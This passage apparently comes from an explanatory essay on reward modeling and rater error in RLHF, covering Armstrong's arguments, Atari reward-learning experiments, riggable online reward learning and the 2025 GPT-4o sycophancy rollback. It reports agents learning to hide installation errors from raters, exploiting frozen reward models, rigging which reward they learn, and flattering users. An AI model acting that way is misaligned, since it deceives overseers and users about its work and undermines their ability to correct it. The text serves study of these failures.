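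The assumption is also vaguer than it looks, because raters who want the same thing can still give different answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for reward modeling in language models) considers a rater who prefers one of two paths in the mistaken belief that the agent will behave perfectly after training. Such a rater might choose a short path along the edge of a cliff, which is fine for a sure-footed robot but terrible for a clumsy one. The paper's human study found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed the preferences they stated. A designer therefore has to decide whether raters are reporting on the events they saw or on what they expect the agent to do next.

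### Armstrong on labels and assumptions

Armstrong does not seem to have published a reply to the DeepMind paper, but he has discussed a very similar case. A social media company wants to show its users less clickbait, so its programmers collect some examples and train a neural network to find more. They label what it finds, retrain it, and repeat until it works well. They could train a network to recognise photographs of dogs in the same way, but labelling clickbait also requires a judgment about what people want. Clickbait is roughly anything that people click on but wouldn't, in the end, want to see, so a programmer who applies the label is judging that somebody's click was a mistake. The theorem applies to programmers too, so they can't have got this judgment from behaviour alone.

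Armstrong doesn't object to this. He argues that people make similar assumptions about one another, so programmers can mostly rely on their own, and that this is the only easy way to proceed for now. But he wants programmers to notice that they are doing it. A programmer who thinks they are fixing a bug may be adding an opinion about what users want, which some users will not share. He also expects these assumptions to be a messy product of evolution, so that a system that extends them to new situations will behave badly and need new patches. The same points apply to raters in reward modeling.

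Armstrong has also written that learning preferences requires at least semi-supervised learning, in which people label some of the data. Reward modeling meets this condition because its data consist of people's judgments. Armstrong and the DeepMind researchers therefore agree more than one might expect from the theorem, though how much the labels can help remains an open question between them.

Armstrong discussed the same question with the reader who made a sandwich. When Armstrong asked for a written version of the constraints the reader considered obvious, the reader sketched a method much like reward modeling. Someone would collect examples of good and bad behaviour, such as making a sandwich and stabbing oneself, and machine learning would find a planner and a reward function that fit them, with a penalty for complexity. The reader admitted that it wasn't clear how to choose the bad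 examples, but expected any obvious way to be fine. Their disagreement is about this step, because whoever chooses the bad examples supplies the normative assumptions. Another participant asked how anyone would know that the constraints were always correct, or that there were enough of them. In a separate post, Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

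Armstrong's alternative is to make the assumptions explicit, and version 0.9 of his research agenda sets out a plan for doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inference and people build in the right assumptions. The plan starts from what happens in someone's head when they imagine two outcomes and judge one better. It collects many of these partial preferences and the person's preferences about their own preferences, then combines them all into a single utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does.

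One of Armstrong's examples is a person who wants to date someone because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If this person rated the date above an evening at home, a standard reward model would learn that the date is good. Armstrong's method would learn that happiness and respect are good, and would steer the person away from the date if they were wrong about what it would bring. It could correct a mistaken belief that the comparison formula would record as a preference.

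The difficulty is finding out what is in someone's head. One critic of an early version of Armstrong's proposal objected that the way people infer each other's values is just as unidentifiable as the values themselves. Armstrong replied that his method examines the brain's internal workings as well as behaviour, then assumes that the judgments it finds there are the person's preferences. This is a legitimate way around the theorem, which concerns only the policy. But the critic expected most neuroscientists to say that nobody could do it within ten years, and Armstrong himself gave his route to safe AI only a little over a 10 percent chance. Reward modeling is much cruder, but developers can use it without first learning to read people's judgments from their brains.

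### A user in unfamiliar conditions

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem with relying on the user. He commented on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), which announced the DeepMind paper on the forum LessWrong, and asked why the paper assumed that the user was safe. People have shown reasonable judgment only in a narrow range of conditions. A very intelligent agent pursuing its reward might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment could fail. Dai thought this could be called a form of reward hacking, but he could not find it in the paper's section on that subject.

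In terms of the comparison formula, Dai worries that β is high in familiar situations and falls towards zero, or below it, in the situations that a powerful agent creates. Good answers in the past would then be little evidence that later ones will be good. As a safeguard, Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could defer to a human or act more cautiously when the reward model is very uncertain, for instance because an input is unlike anything in its training data. Deferring works well if the human understands the situation better than the model does, but in the situations Dai describes, the human may understand no better.

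Leike replied in the same thread that this was "an obviously important problem". He said developers had to be confident that the user was aligned, or would at least notice when their own judgment was unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. He wrote that people at DeepMind were thinking about the problem, but that it was outside the paper's scope. The paper dealt with aligning a single agent to a single user because he and his coauthors considered this the hardest technical part.

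Dai replied that one can't separate the two problems so neatly. In Dai's example, the user is itself an AI, whose values give sensible answers only in a narrow range of cases. Outside that range, it sometimes says "I don't know" and sometimes guesses at random. A second agent tries to help by pursuing those values as hard as it can, and ends up where the user's answers are guesses. The helper is aligned on a simple definition, because it acts on the user's values, but Dai thought many people would find that unacceptable.

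Dai seems right about this. The theorem applies even to one person, and the woman with the cake is a problem for her assistant even if it never has to consider anyone else. Somebody has to decide which of her answers count before anyone can say that an agent is aligned with her. Leike's choice of scope still makes sense as a research strategy. In Dai's charitable version of it, researchers first learn to align an agent with a user they assume to be safe, then use what they learn on the harder problem. Dai asked only that they say this is their strategy and what would remain unsolved if they succeeded, so that alignment does not look easier than it is.

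## What rater errors cost, and attempts to correct them

Every rater model is wrong to some degree, so developers need to know how much error it can contain before the trained agent goes wrong too. Video games are convenient for measuring this because researchers can hide the score from the agent and later compare it with the learned reward.

### Learned rewards in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with the score blacked out. Each agent began by imitating an expert's recorded games. As in the 2017 experiments, a rater then compared pairs of short clips, up to 6,800 pairs per game. In most runs the rater was a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher score. In others the raters were human contractors, so comparing the two kinds of run shows how much human error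 hurts the agents' performance.

In most games the agents did about as well with human raters as with the program, and in Beamrider they did better. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, where the reward learned from people failed to track the score.

The contractors carelessly mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of the pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Other errors came from raters trying to teach the agent. Montezuma's Revenge doesn't deduct points for dying, but the raters penalised deaths anyway, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit when play restarted. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction.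 This created "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

The comparison formula treats a preference for a clip as a report that the clip contains more reward, but these raters were using their answers to encourage the agent. More comparisons would only have made the reward model fit that encouragement more precisely. We can call this an error only because everyone agrees that the score is the goal. Without a score, nobody could tell from the answers whether a rater marked down deaths to teach the agent or because they wanted the character to live.

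Exploits of the reward model are a different kind of failure. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, as with the spider trick in Hero. Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploits when the reward model kept learning from feedback. So more feedback can fix a reward model's mistakes about situations the rater hasn't judged yet, but not the rater's consistent mistakes.

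Even the program, which made no mistakes, recorded only which clip was better, not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to one worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, agents trained on the program's comparisons scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for agents trained on the real score, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies. This is a practical example of Skalse and colleagues' odd result that a perfect rater reveals only the order of the options.

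### Raters who see only part of what happened

An Atari rater sees the whole screen, but someone using a chatbot may not see the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when raters follow the comparison formula exactly but have to guess at what they did not see. Let o be what the rater observes, s a sequence of events that might have produced it, and G(s) the true total reward of those events. If the rater believes in s with probability B(s | o), then they will judge o as if it were worth

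G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where the sum runs over every possible s. Standard reward modeling learns G_obs, so it trains the agent to produce results that look good to the rater.

In one example, an agent has to install two programs, and the rater sees only the log. A failed second installation prints an error message, but the agent can suppress errors. A log that doesn't mention the second program could mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent will learn to hide errors.

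Raters can also err by being too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation prints nothing, so the rater suspects the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log that proves it did the work, even though the rater would prefer not to read one.

Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors *deceptive inflation* and printing the needless log *overjustification*. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, at least one of the two must appear whenever training for what looks best produces a policy that isn't best. Suppose policy a looks best to the rater, but policy b is actually best. Then apparent value minus true value must be larger for a than for b. This difference equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate, so the rater must either overestimate a more than b, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate a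 less than b, which is overjustification.

### Modelling what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters, using two versions of each installation example. Standard training produced the wrong policy in all four cases. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

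The remaining failure has a cause much like the theorem's, in that different reward functions can fit the same answers. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's answers determine only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward function that gives high reward for suppressing errors can therefore fit the answers as well as the true one does. In another example, some of the reward functions that fit lead to even worse behaviour than training on how the behaviour appears to the rater.

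Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small enough mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. But their method requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, and people don't form beliefs in that much detail.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so a standard reward model would learn that being in front of the ball is good. A developer who knew that the raters thought the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping.

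Let λᵢ be how strongly feature i is present in a clip, εᵢ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much the rater values it. The rater's score is Σ εᵢRᵢ, and the clip's true worth is Σ λᵢRᵢ. The developer uses the rater's scores and beliefs to work out R, then applies R to the features actually present. Suppose grasping is the only feature. If the rater believes the hand grasped the ball (ε = 1) and gives the clip a score of 1, then R = 1. The hand never grasped the ball (λ = 0), so the clip's true worth is 0.

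This works only if raters sometimes notice each feature that matters. If an agent can do some kind of damage that no rater ever suspects, the scores contain no information about how bad it is. Someone also has to supply ε. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representation of a clip after asking it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model, which might overlook the same things people do. They call this part of the proposal speculative and ran no experiments. Their approach would at least make the rater model explicit, as Armstrong wanted, but developers would be relying on one AI model to predict what people overlook in another.

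Raters also have beliefs about what an agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* studied these beliefs in an experiment with 259 people. After attention checks and balancing, the analysis kept 46 people in each of three groups. One group watched a self-driving car obey the traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes leaned further towards caution than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only the answers that people were extremely confident about. The evidence is modest, but the intervention was also only a single short video.

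The same paper simulated how a rater's wrong beliefs about an agent affect its performance in a small grid world with cliffs. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the rater knew this, but only 1.71 when the rater expected it to move at random 30 percent of the time. Accurate beliefs did not always help, though. An agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time earned 1.47 with a rater who knew this and 3.11 with a rater who thought it never did. The paper recommends showing raters representative footage of the current agent, and warns that someone could manipulate the ratings by choosing the footage selectively.

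### How much error is tolerable

No correction for rater errors will be exact. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that we should trust a reward-learning method only if small errors in its assumptions about ethics and human psychology cause reasonably small errors in the reward it learns.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examined whether IRL meets this standard. They ask how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when a person acts according to one planner and the observer assumes another. Their distance measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Comparing the reward values directly would mislead, because doubling every reward changes the values but not the choices, while two tiny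 reward functions with opposite signs have similar values but lead to opposite actions.

They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the reward that IRL infers. Suppose someone slightly prefers tea and would choose it over coffee 51 percent of the time, but a habit of reaching to the right, where the coffee is, lowers this to 49 percent. An observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer a preference for coffee. One unwanted coffee hardly matters to someone who barely minds, but an agent might act on the mistake thousands of times.

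Skalse writes that researchers should probably give up on IRL if errors in its assumptions cause disproportionately large errors in its results. Abandoning it would be a loss, since records of behaviour are far more plentiful than feedback. The IRL result doesn't transfer directly to comparisons. The same habit could mislead a reward model, but developers can choose what raters compare and include pairs where the difference is large.

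Sometimes no reward function fits the raters' choices. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study what happens when developers pool the choices of many raters. Suppose one rater ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By the comparison formula, each majority implies a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps together would require A's reward to exceed itself by 2.08. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward, which hides the two-to-one majority in each comparison.

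Dong and colleagues also found that a reward model that draws finer distinctions between answers can expose more of these circular preferences, and that an intermediate level of detail often fitted real preference data best. They model each rater as consistent, so the circles come from disagreement between raters, which the 2018 agenda excluded by considering only one user. The same arithmetic would apply to one person with circular preferences, but they don't investigate how often people have them. Circular preferences show up in the data as a poor fit, unlike a consistent weakness for flattery.

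### Agents that steer what they learn

The rater errors discussed so far do not depend on the agent's goals. Wei Dai objected that a capable agent could change the conditions in which people judge. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed a related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The paper brought Armstrong, who had studied the problem of inferring preferences from irrational agents, together with three DeepMind researchers, Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg.

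The paper's main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking and chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. A child that wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers its reward by 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

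Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn, and *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, the process is uninfluenceable when the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same right answer.

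A process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50 percent chance, so the agent hasn't rigged anything on average. But it will make the swap and then lose on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

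One proposed remedy is to make the agent learn from what would have happened without its interference. For example, designers could tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

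The experiment tested the remedy in a grid of twelve squares, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said, and it was assumed that her answer was correct.

| What the parents say | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
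| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both say the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the standard agent goes to the mother, whose answer it could already predict. When both would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because until it asks it can give the money half credit. When their answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer, though his answer contradicts the mother's half the time.

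The counterfactual agent does well because the experimenters decided that the mother was right about what suits the child. If she were mistaken, the agent would efficiently pursue the wrong goal. The remedy prevents the agent from influencing her answer, but the experimenters still had to supply the normative assumption that her answer should be trusted.

The remedy also conflicts with the Atari results. Ibarz and colleagues needed a person in the loop to catch exploits, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Atari agents had little opportunity to influence their raters, but a chatbot has much more because all of its output is addressed to the person rating it.

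### Approval and users' interests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which what users approved of was not in their interests. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

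Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Such ratings closely resemble those of the rater who gives extra credit for flattery. However, the effect of the ratings can't be isolated because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

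Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval had the same weakness as the feedback used to train the model, so it was poor evidence that the model had improved.

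Feedback also helped expose the problem. Within two days of the release, OpenAI could see from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong. In an earlier statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may enjoy a flattering answer but object to the flattery after using the assistant for a while.

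OpenAI's remedies included testing for sycophancy before release and giving more weight to testers' judgment. Its written standard, the Model Spec, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. This is a normative assumption stated in advance, and the company used it to override users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard won't suit everyone, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that no single default personality could capture every preference among OpenAI's 500 million weekly users.

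Language models can win undeserved approval in ways other than sycophancy. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overestimating how well the models answered questions and programmed.

### Whether AI assistance makes raters more accurate

Recursive reward modeling needs AI helpers that make the user a better judge, and several studies suggest that they can. Lang and Forré report that in a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debates between AI systems helped judges reach the right answer, including in reading comprehension. Training the debaters to be more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it could easily have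 made them less accurate.

The evidence supports recursion less strongly than it seems to. In one of the debate studies, by Kenton and colleagues, weaker language models acted as judges in place of humans. Debate clearly beat the judge answering unaided when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results on other tasks were mixed. A user judging a chip design often has all the information but lacks the expertise to understand it, which is closer to the tasks with mixed results.

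The form of the help matters too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs. But people relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. The helpers in the 2018 agenda mostly supply assessments, such as a report on how well a novel's characters develop. A user who accepts these too readily will pass the helper's errors on to the next agent.
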